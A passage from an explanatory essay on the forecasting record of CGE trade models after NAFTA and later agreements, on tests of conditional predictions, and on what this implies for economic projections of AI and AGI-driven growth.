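Kehoe and colleagues took the predictions for NAFTA from Caliendo and Parro's computer code and compared them with changes in trade from 1991 to 2006 in 20 industries. The average correlation was −0.01, no better than GTAP's on the later agreements, but correlations varied widely between individual trade flows. The model did fairly well on US exports to Mexico (0.54) and Canada (0.35), and on Canadian exports to the United States (0.36). It did badly on Mexican exports to the United States (−0.17), and worse on Canadian exports to Mexico (−0.46) and Mexican exports to Canada (−0.68).

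Even the good results need careful interpretation. The 0.35 for US exports to Canada comes from a run that includes tariff changes outside NAFTA. With only NAFTA's tariff cuts, the figure drops to 0.05.

Kehoe and colleagues call another of their results "disturbing". When they removed purchases of inputs between industries from the model, the average correlation was −0.05, compared with −0.06 for the full model with the same tariff cuts. Links between industries are a main reason for using a CGE model, but here they did not make the predictions more accurate.

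They do see promise in the newer approach, but even if the theory is right, the model is harder to use before a trade agreement than after one. Once an agreement takes effect, economists can infer from the trade figures how far trade costs fell, put that number into the model and get a better fit. Beforehand, they know the tariff schedule but can only guess at changes in paperwork, regulation and the cost of finding customers.

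### Goods that hardly anyone traded before

Kehoe's explanation for the poor rankings starts from the Armington assumption that home-made and imported goods are imperfect substitutes. In its simplest form, the assumption makes imports (M) relative to home-made goods (H) depend on their prices:

M/H = k × (price of home goods ÷ price of imports)^σ

Here σ is the Armington elasticity, and k is a constant the modeller sets to match the base year. Suppose σ is 5 and the agreement removes a 10 per cent tariff. The price ratio rises by a factor of 1.1, so imports relative to home goods rise by a factor of 1.1^5, or 61 per cent. If sales of home goods hardly change, imports of $100 million rise to about $161 million, and imports of $100,000 rise to about $161,000. If nobody imported a product in the base year, k is zero, so its imports stay at zero however far the tariff falls.

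The model therefore scales up existing trade, even in an industry that trades little only because of the barriers.

Actual trade has grown differently. Kehoe and Kim Ruhl examined about 1,900 pairs of countries over 25 years and found that, after trade agreements, trade grew disproportionately in products that the countries had previously traded little or not at all. Many products fall into this group. When they ranked about 1,855 products by the value of Canada's exports to Mexico, the six biggest made up a tenth of the total, and the 1,326 smallest made up another tenth. Trade between Canada and Mexico, where Caliendo and Parro's model did worst, followed the same pattern. Between 1992 and 2006, Mexico's least-traded exports to Canada grew by 206 per cent relative to GDP, and its other exports to Canada grew by 56 per cent.

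The reason small trade flows grow so fast is less certain. One explanation that Kehoe and colleagues favour is the cost of finding customers. In a 2010 model by Costas Arkolakis, each additional customer in a foreign market costs more to reach than the last, so firms with few customers there can expand more cheaply than firms with many. The better-known theories of Eaton and Kortum and of Marc Melitz do not produce this fast growth in small flows, at least with their usual parameters, so replacing the Armington assumption with one of them would not by itself fix the problem.

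The explanation accounts for the wrong ranking of industries much better than for the underestimate of total trade. According to the write-up of Kehoe's talk, products with little or no earlier trade accounted for 10 per cent of trade growth among the NAFTA countries, and 26 per cent between the United States and Chile, China and South Korea. If 90 per cent of NAFTA's trade growth came from products the countries were already trading, the models must have missed most of that growth too. However, the share depends on how one defines a new product. Kehoe and colleagues also cite Russell Hillberry and Christine McDaniel, who found that new varieties from Mexico made up most of the growth in US trade after NAFTA.

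Changes in productivity may partly explain the models' poor trade forecasts. Daniel Trefler found that, after the Canada–US agreement, productivity rose significantly at plants in the Canadian industries with the largest tariff cuts, while the least productive plants shed workers. The standard models hold each industry's productivity fixed unless the modeller changes it. Kehoe concluded in 2003 that the models would need to capture changes in productivity to predict changes in the economy as a whole.

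### A one-variable rival

If this account of the rankings is right, a forecaster should be able to predict which industries will grow without solving a model. Kehoe, Rossbach and Ruhl (2015) devised a way to do this in *Using the new products margin to predict the industry-level impact*, and Kehoe and colleagues later applied it to the four agreements on which they had tested GTAP.

They rank all the products that one country sells to another by average value over three years in which the agreement has not yet had much effect. Starting with the smallest, they add up the products' values until they reach a tenth of total trade, and call these the least-traded products. Then they calculate the share of each industry's exports that these products make up, and predict that industries with a higher share will grow faster.

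This single number did better than GTAP on all eight trade flows. Its correlation with actual growth averaged 0.49, and was between 0.48 and 0.61 for seven of the flows but only 0.07 for Chile's exports to China. For NAFTA, the correlation averaged 0.33, compared with −0.01 for Caliendo and Parro's model, although their model did better on three of the six flows.

Predicting how much each industry will grow, not just the order, requires two more estimates from data available before the agreement: how much trade usually responds to a tariff cut, and how much faster the least-traded products grow. The method predicted that exports of metal products to Mexico would grow by 90.9 per cent, and they grew by 94.8 per cent. But it predicted that Canada's share of those exports would grow by 238 per cent, and Canada's exports grew by 2,699 per cent. This error hardly affects the total because the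 United States supplied 99.7 per cent of the exports in 1989. Individual products were even more erratic. Among the least-traded products, exports of wrenches and spanners fell slightly, while those of miscellaneous nickel articles rose by 1,807 per cent.

A correlation of 0.49 leaves about three quarters of the variation between industries unexplained. Kehoe and Ruhl found the pattern behind the method in data for 1980 to 2005, which include NAFTA, so NAFTA is not an independent test of the method. The four later agreements are a better test. Small trade flows also tend to grow quickly during periods of rapid growth, even without an agreement, so the method may be predicting growth that the agreement did not cause. The method also does not predict wages, prices or GDP. Kehoe calls it "atheoretical" and hopes that it will lead to better models.

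The result is still awkward for the CGE modellers. Their model uses data on production, taxes, tariffs and purchases between industries, yet it ranked the industries less accurately than one number from the trade statistics.

Getting trade growth wrong also affects income estimates. Kehoe and colleagues explain that in many trade models, a country's gain from cheaper trade depends only on how far the share of spending on domestically made goods falls and on the trade elasticity ε, which measures how strongly imports respond to trade costs.

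real income after ÷ real income before = (home share after ÷ home share before)^(−1/ε)

Suppose ε is 5. If the home share falls from 80 to 75 per cent, real income rises by 1.3 per cent. A model that projects a fall to only 79.5 per cent will put the gain at 0.13 per cent. In *Improving the Analysis of Trade Policy* (2018), the same group (Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach) suggests building the least-traded products into the standard model, and expects the revised model to show larger gains from trade agreements.

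### South Korea and Canada

Rosnick and Baker tested projections that the US International Trade Commission published in 2007, before a US trade agreement with South Korea took effect in 2012. The Commission had used a CGE model to project how the agreement would change US exports and imports in 38 industries. Rosnick and Baker assumed that, without the agreement, trade in each industry would have continued its trend from 2006–08 to 2009–11. They then checked whether departures from that trend in 2013–15 matched the Commission's projections.

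They found no sign that the projections for exports matched what happened. Perfect projections would give a coefficient of 1, but their four versions of the calculation gave −7.1, 0.003, −0.04 and −0.05, none statistically different from zero. The results for imports are more mixed than their conclusion that the model "misidentified the winning and losing industries" suggests. Three of the four coefficients are positive, and one of them, 0.7 in the version that screens out extreme cases, is statistically significant.

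Their baseline is also shaky because it projects forward a trend that runs through the worst recession since the 1930s. Their regressions appear to give a tiny industry the same weight as a large one, and some of their most striking examples are industries in which the two countries probably trade very little, such as sugar and coal. The study is reasonable evidence that the Commission's export rankings were of little use, but weak evidence about its import rankings.

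Rosnick and Baker put more weight on the trade balance. The US deficit in goods with South Korea rose from $13.2 billion in 2011 to $28.3 billion in 2015, and deficits also rose after NAFTA and after the United States normalised trade with China. They accept that the agreements may not have caused these increases. They object that these unpredicted changes were far larger than any effect the models predicted, and that the models assume an agreement cannot reduce total demand or employment.

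The evidence on the 1989 Canada–US agreement is harder to interpret, partly because Kehoe has cited the same study both for and against the models. Alan Fox, later one of the Trade Commission economists, evaluated the Michigan model's projections for that agreement in his doctoral research. Kehoe's 2014 slides list Fox's study under the heading CGE models "can do a good job", along with a Spanish tax reform that Kehoe also counts as a success. The 2016 paper lists it among four studies that found the models did poorly on NAFTA.

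In a later paper, *Evaluating the Success of a CGE Model*, Fox (2004) examined the combined effect of the Canada–US agreement and NAFTA. His preliminary results suggest that the Michigan model did best on the flows that were already large, between the United States and each of its neighbours, and had difficulty with industries that had traded little before. The results support Kehoe's diagnosis, but make the Canada–US agreement a poor example of either clear success or failure.

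An earlier assessment was harsher. According to Rosnick and Baker, Ricardo Grinspun found in 1991 that predictions from different models of the Canada–US agreement differed widely on which industries would gain, and that none matched the changes in output well. But the two countries were still phasing out their tariffs in 1991, so it was early to judge.

### The same agreement, scored differently

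The strongest evidence against the critics comes from a preliminary draft by Fox, Shikher and Tsigas, who tested how well GTAP would have predicted NAFTA's effects. They ran it on 1992 data, removed tariffs and other policy barriers between the three countries, and compared the results with actual changes from 1989 to 2008. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 for GTAP, 0.31 for the original Michigan model, and 0.95 for a model based on Eaton and Kortum's theory.

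GTAP's correlation, recalculated from the study's figures without textiles, is still 0.83. The result therefore doesn't depend on textiles alone, although they had the heaviest protection and some of the largest changes.

Fox and colleagues' results differ sharply from those of Kehoe and colleagues, although both studies cover NAFTA and nearly the same years. For Mexico's exports to the United States, Kehoe and colleagues found a correlation of −0.17 with Caliendo and Parro's model, while Fox and colleagues found 0.98 with another model built on the same theory.

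Much of the difference probably comes from what each team measured. Kehoe and colleagues measured export growth, whereas Fox and colleagues measured each country's share of its partner's imports. Suppose Americans start buying twice as many imported clothes from every country. Mexico's clothing exports to the United States double, and a model that considers only tariffs will fail to predict the increase. But Mexico's share of US clothing imports stays the same, so the increase causes no error in the model's prediction of that share. The share is a fairer test of how well a model captures the effects of tariff preferences, but export growth is closer to what a government needs if it wants to know which industries will expand.

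Fox and colleagues made the task easier in other ways. They used eight broad manufacturing industries, whereas Kehoe and colleagues used 20 industries. They included barriers other than tariffs, which more than doubled the protection removed in Mexico, from 13.7 to 31.4 per cent. Their figures for those barriers date from 1999 to 2001, so a forecaster in 1992 could not have had them. They also left trade between Canada and Mexico out of the headline correlation, on the grounds that it is only about 1 per cent of NAFTA trade.

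All their models failed on that small flow. Mexico's share of Canada's wood imports, for example, rose by 1,580 per cent from a tiny base, while GTAP had predicted a rise of 14 per cent. GTAP also underestimated the growth of total trade. It predicted that US exports would rise by 11 per cent and Canadian exports by 24 per cent, but they rose by 39 and 67 per cent relative to GDP. The two camps disagree about whether the models can rank industries, but both find that the models greatly underestimate trade growth and fail where there was little trade before.

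The large errors in the original NAFTA projections were in trade. Fox and colleagues write that later research generally found that the agreement had small effects on employment, prices and welfare, much as the models had predicted.

### From new goods to new work

Kehoe, Rosnick and Baker were writing about trade, and extending their argument to AI is an inference based on a similarity in how the models work. A CGE model of AI scales up the industries, occupations and tasks in its base year, just as a CGE model of trade scales up its base-year trade flows. In Lennox and Dixon's model of Australia, for example, firms can change how they get existing tasks done, but nobody can enter an occupation that did not exist in the data. If AI's largest effects come through products and jobs that are now tiny or don't exist, the model will fail to predict them for the same reason that the Sobarzo model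 failed to predict the growth of so many Mexican imports.

On this view, the detailed AI results are the least trustworthy. Lennox and Dixon rank industries when they project which will gain workers and which will lose them, and GTAP failed to rank industries correctly in the tests by Kehoe and colleagues. The WTO projects growth in world trade, the quantity that CGE models have underestimated most consistently.

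The inference is weaker for GDP. The models predicted too little change in trade, and by analogy an AI projection that leaves out new activity would put GDP too low. But projected GDP also depends on productivity gains that the modeller supplies, and if those are too high, the two errors will partly cancel. The trade record doesn't show which error would be larger, or whether new activity will matter as much for AI as it did for trade between Canada and Mexico. The models did worst on that trade, which was only about 1 per cent of the NAFTA total.

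## The view that they should be judged on conditional questions

Kehoe's correlations compare the projected effect of a trade agreement with all the changes in trade over the following years. Defenders of CGE models consider this the wrong comparison because the projections estimate only what the agreement would change if other conditions stayed the same. After a tariff cut, steel exports can end up far from the projected figure even if the estimate of the tariff's effect was right.

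Dixon and Rimmer raise this objection to Kehoe's verdict on the Michigan model. Kehoe based that verdict partly on Mexican exports, which grew by 140.6 per cent between 1988 and 1999, far more than the model projected. Dixon and Rimmer ask, "what about all the other factors that affected Mexican trade volumes"? One of them was the collapse of the peso in 1994 and 1995, which made Mexican goods much cheaper abroad.

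### Theory with numbers

Shoven and Whalley (1992) say they aim to turn general equilibrium theory into realistic models of actual economies for evaluating particular policies. In this tradition, modellers calibrate a model and use it to work out what the theory implies, often without testing it against later events. Adão, Costinot and Donaldson (2025), in *Putting Quantitative Models to the Test*, call this "theory with numbers". They trace it to Shoven and Whalley's *Applied General-Equilibrium Models of Taxation and International Trade* (1984) and say it now prevails in trade economics.

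Such models are useful for separating causes that operate at the same time. Johansen used his model to study farm employment in Norway, a contentious subject among economists in 1960. A growing population needed more food, which drew workers into farming, while better methods reduced the number of workers that farms needed. Johansen fed the growth of capital, employment, population and technology into the model one at a time. The first three raised farm employment, but technical change lowered it by more. Employment statistics could not have separated these effects, because they record only the net result.

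Whalley and Lisandro Abrego did something similar for British wages. Between 1979 and 1995, skilled workers' wages rose by about 25 per cent relative to unskilled workers' wages, and economists disagreed about whether cheap imports or new technology was responsible. *The Use of Literature Based Elasticity Estimates in Calibrated Models* (Huang and Whalley, 2003) describes how Whalley and Abrego calibrated a model to both years, then removed either the change in import prices or the change in technology and solved the model for 1995 again. Huang and Whalley write that their own extension of this work contains "no hypothesis testing and no forecast", and they offer it as an aid to judgement.

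Dixon and Rimmer concede that there is little evidence to validate most modern CGE results, and they rely partly on rough calculations to check them. Suppose a model of a $20-a-ton carbon tax in the United States shows emissions falling from 6 billion to 5 billion tons. The first ton costs almost nothing to cut and the last costs $20, so the average cost is about $10 a ton and the total loss should be about $10 billion. If the model gives a very different figure, the modeller has to explain why or distrust the result.

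Dixon and Rimmer also make a model reproduce several years of history, then examine the changes in tastes and technology required to match it. At first, their model could match US data for 1992 to 1998 only with an implausible shift in American tastes away from nearly every kind of food. The problem disappeared when they assumed that spending on food rises more slowly with income than they had first thought.

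Such checks catch mistakes, but they depend on the modeller's own sense of what is plausible. Dixon and Rimmer's *Validation in Computable General Equilibrium Modeling* (2013) lists five assurances that a user might want, the last of which is that the model has "forecasting credentials". Dixon and Rimmer accept forecasting tests and have run them on their own model of US industries, but they object to using such a test to judge an estimate of one policy's effect.

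### How a correct model can score near zero

The observed change in an industry's trade is the sum of two parts, the effect of the agreement and the effect of everything else. Suppose that a model predicts the first part perfectly for every industry, and that the second part is unrelated to it. Adão and colleagues show that the correlation between predicted and observed changes is then:

correlation = 1 ÷ √(1 + V)

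V is the variance of the other events' effects across industries divided by the variance of the agreement's effects. If the two variances are equal, a perfect model scores 0.71. If the standard deviation of the other effects is ten times that of the agreement's, V is 100 and a perfect model scores 0.10. With only a few dozen industries, chance can easily move the measured score by 0.1 or 0.2 in either direction, so even a perfect model would sometimes score below zero. GTAP's scores on the four later agreements average about zero, as we would expect from either a useless model or a good model of small tariff cuts.

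Kehoe's other measure, the slope of the line fitted through predicted and actual changes, is fairer in this respect. Unrelated events scatter the industries around the line but don't systematically tilt it, so a correct model should still have a slope near 1. The Sobarzo model's slope was −0.77, but its correlation of −0.12 across 21 industries implies a standard error of roughly 1.5, so 1 is well within the margin of error. Kehoe's data for that model are too noisy to show whether it was right about NAFTA's effects on different industries.

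Taken to its extreme, this defence would let modellers dismiss any evidence against their models, because they can always blame a bad result on other events. Adão and colleagues try to avoid this problem by testing the policy's effect separately from those events.

### A test of the tariffs' effect alone

Their test subtracts the predicted change from the observed change for each good. If the prediction is right, the remainder is the effect of everything else. If the tariffs were also set independently of everything else, the remainders should be the same, on average, for goods with large tariff increases and goods with small ones. If the averages differ, the remainders still include some of the tariffs' effect, which the model therefore predicted wrongly.

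Suppose a government puts a 10 per cent tariff on two of four imported goods, chosen at random. In model A, importers pass the whole tariff on to buyers. In model B, foreign sellers cut their prices and absorb most of it. Model A is right, but the economists testing the models don't know that. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Good | Tariff | Observed price change | Model A | Remainder | Model B | Remainder |
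|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairs | 10% | +40% | +10% | +30 | +2% | +38 |
| Lamps | 10% | −16% | +10% | −26 | +2% | −18 |
| Toys | 0 | −20% | 0 | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Bicycles | 0 | +24% | 0 | +24 | 0 | +24 |

Both models look poor as forecasts, and both have a correlation of 0.19 with the observed changes. Correlation doesn't distinguish between them because it ignores the size of the predictions, but the remainders do. Under model A, the remainders average 2 for both taxed and untaxed goods. Under model B, they average 10 for taxed goods and 2 for untaxed goods, and this gap of 8 points is exactly the amount by which model B underestimates the tariff's effect.

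Adão and colleagues express this as a single statistic:

β = average of z × (observed change − predicted change)

In the simplest version, z is a good's tariff increase minus the average increase. Here, z is +5 for chairs and lamps and −5 for toys and bicycles. β is 0 for model A and 20 for model B.

The example works out exactly only because the other events happen to balance. If the random draw had picked chairs and bicycles, whose prices were rising anyway, even the correct model would have shown a gap of 50 points. With thousands of goods and tariffs, such coincidences mostly average out, and the economists can calculate how large a β could arise by chance.

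In a real economy, a tariff on chairs also affects the price of lamps, so Adão and colleagues prefer a z that combines all the tariff changes, weighting each by its effect on the good in the model being tested. They also scale z so that β estimates the average error in the model's prediction for national welfare. β has this meaning only if the model is right about the relative importance of different tariffs for each good, though it can be wrong about the size of their effects.

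The test also works on models that fit the data perfectly. In the lecture slides *Estimating the Effects of Globalization*, Donaldson explains that such a model fits because it treats every unexplained change as a shift in tastes or technology. If those shifts are larger wherever tariffs rose, the model has wrongly attributed an effect of the tariffs to tastes or technology.

### When a worse model has a higher correlation

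Adão and colleagues first tried the test on sets of 1,500 simulated economies, with random tariffs and random changes in tastes and productivity. They had written the true model, so they knew whether the model they were testing was correct. At the threshold they used, a sound test should wrongly reject a correct model about 5 per cent of the time. Their test did so regardless of how large the changes in tastes and productivity were, while the correlation for the same correct model fell as those changes grew.

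Next they tested a model that was wrong about how much of each official tariff importers paid. As the true share rose, the model increasingly underestimated the tariffs' effects, and the test rejected it more often. But the correlation between predictions and outcomes went up, because the tariffs now accounted for more of the changes in the data and the model still had the pattern of their effects right, though not the size.

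Modellers sometimes estimate an elasticity from the same tariffs they later use to test the model, and another set of simulations shows that this can make a test too easy to pass. The model in these simulations was wrong about how strongly import quantities respond to tariffs. When the elasticity came from earlier studies, a simple version of the test and the preferred version each rejected the model about half the time. When the elasticity was estimated from the simulated tariffs, the welfare predictions were just as wrong. The preferred version rejected the model at a similar rate, but the simple version rejected it far less often because it was too similar to the calculation that had produced the elasticity.

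### The 2018–19 tariffs

In 2018 the United States raised tariffs on many imports, and China and other trading partners retaliated. In 2020 Pablo Fajgelbaum and three co-authors used a trade model covering 71 partner countries and about 10,000 products to estimate that the tariffs on both sides cost the United States $7.2 billion, or 0.04 per cent of GDP. Adão and colleagues tested that estimate on 24,193 changes in import prices, export prices and tariff revenues, the three things that welfare depends on in the model.

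The correlation between predicted and observed changes was only 0.04. If the model was right, the effects of other events typically varied about 25 times as much as those of the tariffs. In their test, Adão and colleagues estimated β at 0.15 per cent of GDP with a standard error of 0.23, so they could not reject the model's predictions.

They describe 0.15 per cent as a small error, but it is almost four times the model's predicted loss of 0.04 per cent. The margin of error runs from about −0.3 to +0.6 per cent of GDP, so a true loss several times larger than predicted would have passed the test, and so would a gain. The test therefore supports the conclusion that the tariffs had a small effect on American welfare, but not that the effect was a loss of 0.04 per cent, or even that it was a loss.

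The model does less well on individual outcomes. Its predictions for import prices and tariff revenue both failed when tested separately. Import prices responded to the tariffs about two and a half times as strongly as predicted, and tariff revenue about three times. Higher import prices reduce welfare in the model while tariff revenue adds to it, so errors in the two can offset each other in the total. The predictions for export prices passed, but the standard error was so large that the test was very unlikely to reject them.

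Adão and colleagues also checked whether the test could reject anything. They changed three elasticities in the model, one at a time, and tested each version. The test rejected some values of the two elasticities that describe how foreign buyers and sellers respond to prices. It rejected no values of the third, but changing that one made little difference to welfare. The version furthest from the original that still passed gave a welfare result higher by 0.09 per cent of GDP, more than twice the size of the predicted loss.

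This is good evidence that a low correlation doesn't settle whether a model is right about a policy, but much weaker evidence that CGE models in general are right. It covers one model and one episode. In a related 2023 paper, Adão and colleagues tested a version of the same model on how the trade war redistributed income among US industries and states, and could not reject those predictions either. But Fajgelbaum and his co-authors estimated their elasticities from the 2018 tariffs after the event, while officials who project the effects of a trade agreement have to choose theirs beforehand.

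The test also assumes that the tariffs were unrelated to other events affecting the same goods. If the US government had tended to pick products whose prices were already rising, a correct model could fail the test. Trade agreements are harder to use for this kind of test because the largest tariff cuts fall on the most protected industries, which may have been growing or shrinking for other reasons.

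### What a test for AI would need

In principle the method works for technology as well as tariffs, as Adão and colleagues point out. The hardest requirement would be AI adoption that varies across many industries or places for reasons unrelated to demand. Firms with many orders may buy more AI because they can afford it, and growth that came from the orders would then look like an effect of AI in a comparison of heavy and light users. Better variation would come from a software supplier that switched on AI features for its customers in an arbitrary sequence, or from professional rules that happened to allow AI in some states and forbid it in others.

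Economists would also have to measure the shock. Governments publish tariff rates, but nobody publishes the productivity gain that AI brings to each industry. If economists used the model to infer the gain, they would be testing the model and the inference together. They would also need a prediction of employment or wages after a set period, such as three years, which a comparative static model such as Lennox and Dixon's doesn't calculate.

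The available labour market data don't allow this test, because they don't include an independent reason why some workers got AI and others didn't. DEWR, Australia's employment department, compared occupations by their exposure to automation by generative AI. Between November 2022 and February 2026, employment grew by 5.6 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 9.5 per cent in the least exposed fifth. AI may explain part of the difference, but highly exposed occupations also differ from the others in ways unrelated to AI, such as how fast demand for their work was already growing. Because exposure is a feature of the job, this comparison can't separate AI's effect from those other differences.

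The workplace experiments behind the OECD's projections come closer, since they compare people who have AI with people who don't. But they measure how much more work people get done with AI, which is an input to a CGE model rather than one of its results.

Even with ideal data, the test would miss an error of the same size in every outcome. If AI raised output by 10 per cent in every industry and a model predicted 5 per cent in every industry, the remainders would all be 5 percentage points and the model would pass. Economists could use the test to check which industries or occupations gain relative to others, but it might reveal little about AI's effect on total GDP, the headline figure in most of the projections. For the same reason, the test could partly miss the NAFTA models' underestimate of total trade growth.

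Success on tariffs would not carry over to AI either. Adão and colleagues warn that a model might predict the effects of rainfall very well and still be wrong about tariffs, because the two can work through different parts of the model. The result for the US–China tariffs is therefore little evidence of how well an equilibrium model handles AI. The same reasoning weakens the critics' inference from NAFTA, unless the failing they identified, the inability to create new trade, also applies to AI.

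### How people read the AI projections

The conditional defence matters only to users who have a conditional question. Modellers usually word their results as answers to such questions. Lennox and Dixon call the run behind their 29.8 per cent figure a "reference simulation". EY's report says that higher productivity "may" bring more investment, and gives ranges for the gains in GDP and jobs.

The wording became less cautious as EY's figures reached the public. The headline of EY's press release used the top of the range, although EY warned in the text that the benefits would "depend critically on workforce mobility and targeted reskilling". Michael West Media's *Report reveals extent of AI boost to Australian economy* (2026) opened with doubt about the modelling and said that AI "could" raise productivity by up to 2.4 per cent. It then reported that this "would result in" a $116 billion increase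 in GDP and 44,000 more jobs, the highest figures in EY's ranges.

Dixon and Rimmer's experience with their own clients is better evidence than a single news story of how governments and companies read such projections. They report that public and private clients want to know both how the economy will develop and how a particular change will affect it, and that organisations use CGE forecasts for industries, regions and groups of workers when they decide on investments.

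A conditional estimate suits a government deciding whether to subsidise AI, which needs to know what difference AI makes. It is not enough for an agency deciding how many electricians to train, which needs to know how many jobs there will be. Lennox and Dixon's figure of 124,000 additional technicians and tradespeople is relative to a projected Australia without generative AI, so the actual number of those jobs could still fall if construction slumped.

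## The view that AI calls for other methods

Critics and defenders of CGE models argue mostly about tariffs, which change prices and trade flows but leave the economy working much as it did. Some economists and AI researchers expect advanced AI to change how the economy works. They make their case with growth models, which track output, capital and technology over decades and usually have no separate industries. If they are right, a CGE model calibrated to a recent year could forecast AI's effects poorly even if it forecasts the effects of tariffs well.

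Their argument is strongest on calibration. A standard CGE model takes its weight on labour from the base year, when there was a lot of work that only people could do. AI that takes over such work changes that weight, and the base-year data don't show by how much. Lennox and Dixon partly avoid this problem by letting firms automate tasks when it is profitable, but in their main run firms automate less than a tenth of tasks.

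A CGE model can leave out AI's effect on research, as well as new tasks and industries missing from the base-year table. In most growth theory, lasting growth comes from new ideas, so AI that does research could raise growth year after year. The model cannot produce that effect if its productivity gains are set outside it.

The scale of investment may also be outside the models' usual range. In Lennox and Dixon's results, investment rises by about 6 percentage points of GDP. In *GATE*, Epoch AI's growth model, investment in computing alone may exceed 10 per cent of world GDP, roughly 50 times its level in early 2025. Some of the extra output is then invested in better AI, a feedback loop that a comparative static model cannot represent.

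### An economy in which machines can do everything

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task humans can. They rank all tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below a threshold, which rises as technology improves.

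The tasks complement each other, so plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another. With the elasticity of substitution of 0.5 that Korinek and Suh use, output Y depends on capital K, labour L, a productivity constant A and the share of tasks that machines can do, Φ:

Y = A ÷ [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L], as long as Φ is below K/(K + L)

Y = A × (K + L), once Φ is above it

In the first case, machines do all the tasks they can, and workers are scarce in the tasks that remain. In the second, there are too few machines to do all the tasks they can, so workers do some of those tasks too, and a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital.

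Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 4.6 units of capital, one unit of labour and about 61 per cent of tasks automated. With these amounts of capital and labour, the switch comes when 4.6/5.6, or 82 per cent, of tasks are automated. The table applies their equations with capital held fixed.

| Share of tasks automated | Output (start = 100) | Wage (start = 100) | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
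| 61% | 100 | 100 | 66% |
| 70% | 119 | 83 | 46% |
| 80% | 131 | 44 | 22% |
| 82% or more | 131 | 36 | 18% |

The wage falls by almost two thirds while some tasks still require people. Saving counteracts this by adding machines, which makes the remaining human work scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation, which workers lose for good if machines can eventually do everything.

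Growth, on the other hand, takes off. In an ordinary economy, extra machines are worth less and less because there are too few people to work with them. Under full automation that limit disappears, and long-run growth is:

growth = (A − discount rate − depreciation) ÷ η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.10) ÷ 2 = 18 per cent a year

The discount rate and η describe how willing households are to save. The 18 per cent follows from the assumption that a unit of capital yields 0.5 units of output a year. If it yielded 0.3, the same formula would give 8 per cent.

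Projected wages depend even more on the modeller's assumptions. In Korinek and Suh's model, output and wages both rise by about 2 per cent a year if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never automate them all. If machines automate every task within five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but some tasks remain hard to automate and wages start to recover around the ninth year. Adding a natural resource in fixed supply makes wages peak after about ten years, even with slow automation, and growth eventually stops. These differences come mainly from assumptions about how hard the hardest human tasks are for a machine, which nobody has been able to observe.

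Restrepo (2025) reaches a milder result for wages in *We Won't be Missed*, which assumes that AI can do all work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Output then grows as fast as computing power. Workers earn at most what it would cost to replace them with computers, which on average is more than they earned before AGI. But their pay no longer grows in step with the economy, so the labour share falls towards zero, a far larger drop than in Lennox and Dixon's model.

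### GATE

Korinek and Suh assume a schedule for automation, whereas *GATE* makes automation depend on how much the world spends on AI. It solves for the spending plan that gives households the most valuable stream of consumption over time, as if a single planner ran the world economy.

The loop starts with investment in chips and data centres, and in research on better hardware and software. These determine "effective compute", the number of calculations available, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. Better hardware improves only new chips, but better software also improves all those already installed. Building faster raises costs more than proportionally. About 30 per cent of the computing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.

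Effective compute then determines which tasks AI can do. Up to a threshold, training a larger AI system automates no new tasks. Beyond it, every tenfold increase in training compute raises the share of tasks AI can do by the same number of percentage points, until AI can do them all. Suppose AI can do 10 per cent of tasks at the threshold and needs a million times more compute to do them all. A million is six tenfold steps, so each step automates another 15 per cent of tasks. Running a system for longer can also increase the range of tasks it can do, within limits.

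Compute not used for training powers "digital workers", which work alongside people on the automated tasks. People do the other tasks alone. The work of both, along with capital and natural resources, produces output. Some of that output goes into more chips and research, and the cycle repeats.

Potlogea and Ho, two of the model's builders, report in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that world growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. Growth can be this fast even though the other 70 per cent are bottlenecks, because partial automation can still greatly increase the economy's total labour input. With the model's default elasticity of about 0.6, this input would be about 2.5 times as large as with no automation if AI did 30 per cent of tasks in unlimited amounts and all workers moved to the others, or 1.7 times if nobody could change tasks.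 Such an increase within a few years would make the economy grow very fast.

Potlogea and Ho also tried to slow growth in the model. They assumed that AI companies miss out on some of the returns to their research, that investors are unsure how far automation could go, and that workers cannot change tasks. Growth was still 12 per cent a year once AI had automated 40 per cent of tasks.

Potlogea and Ho do not believe the model's near-term figures, however. They call its default projection of 23 per cent growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely" and recommend the model only for qualitative insights. The model also put the optimal level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and far more than investors were spending. Allowing for uncertainty and weaker returns to research lowered this only to about 15 per cent of world output. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some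 evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that investors may account for something the model omits.

GATE also leaves out half of what its supporters find missing from CGE models. It has no new tasks, and in the model AI speeds up research only on computing, not on medicines or materials. It does not calculate wages, prices or interest rates, so it cannot replace a CGE model for most of the questions governments ask.

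Adding the wider effect on research changes the result's path over time as well as its size. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses a climate-economy model in which the best rate of AI investment falls over time if AI only speeds up innovation, because ideas get harder to find, but generally rises if AI only automates tasks. A CGE model that represents both effects as a single rise in productivity would miss this difference.

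### Weak links

Charles Jones of Stanford takes the possibility of explosive growth seriously but expects it to come slowly. He compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and AI provides unlimited amounts of some tasks, while the resources for the others stay the same. If the unlimited tasks made up 2 per cent of costs, output rises by about 2 per cent. If they made up half, output doubles, and at 90 per cent it grows tenfold. Most of the gain therefore comes when few tasks remain to be automated. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links.

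Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, quantify this using about 70 years of US data. They find that machines improved at their tasks much faster than people did at theirs, and that growth came from moving more tasks to machines. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, almost none of the growth in US business total factor productivity since then would have occurred.

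They then run the process forward, with machines taking over more of both production and research. Growth eventually rises to at least 5 per cent a year, but in their January 2026 draft output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and 19 per cent higher by 2060, than it would have been at a constant growth rate. In one version of the model income becomes infinite in finite time, and in another a few human tasks hold growth back forever, but the two versions look very similar for the first 75 years.

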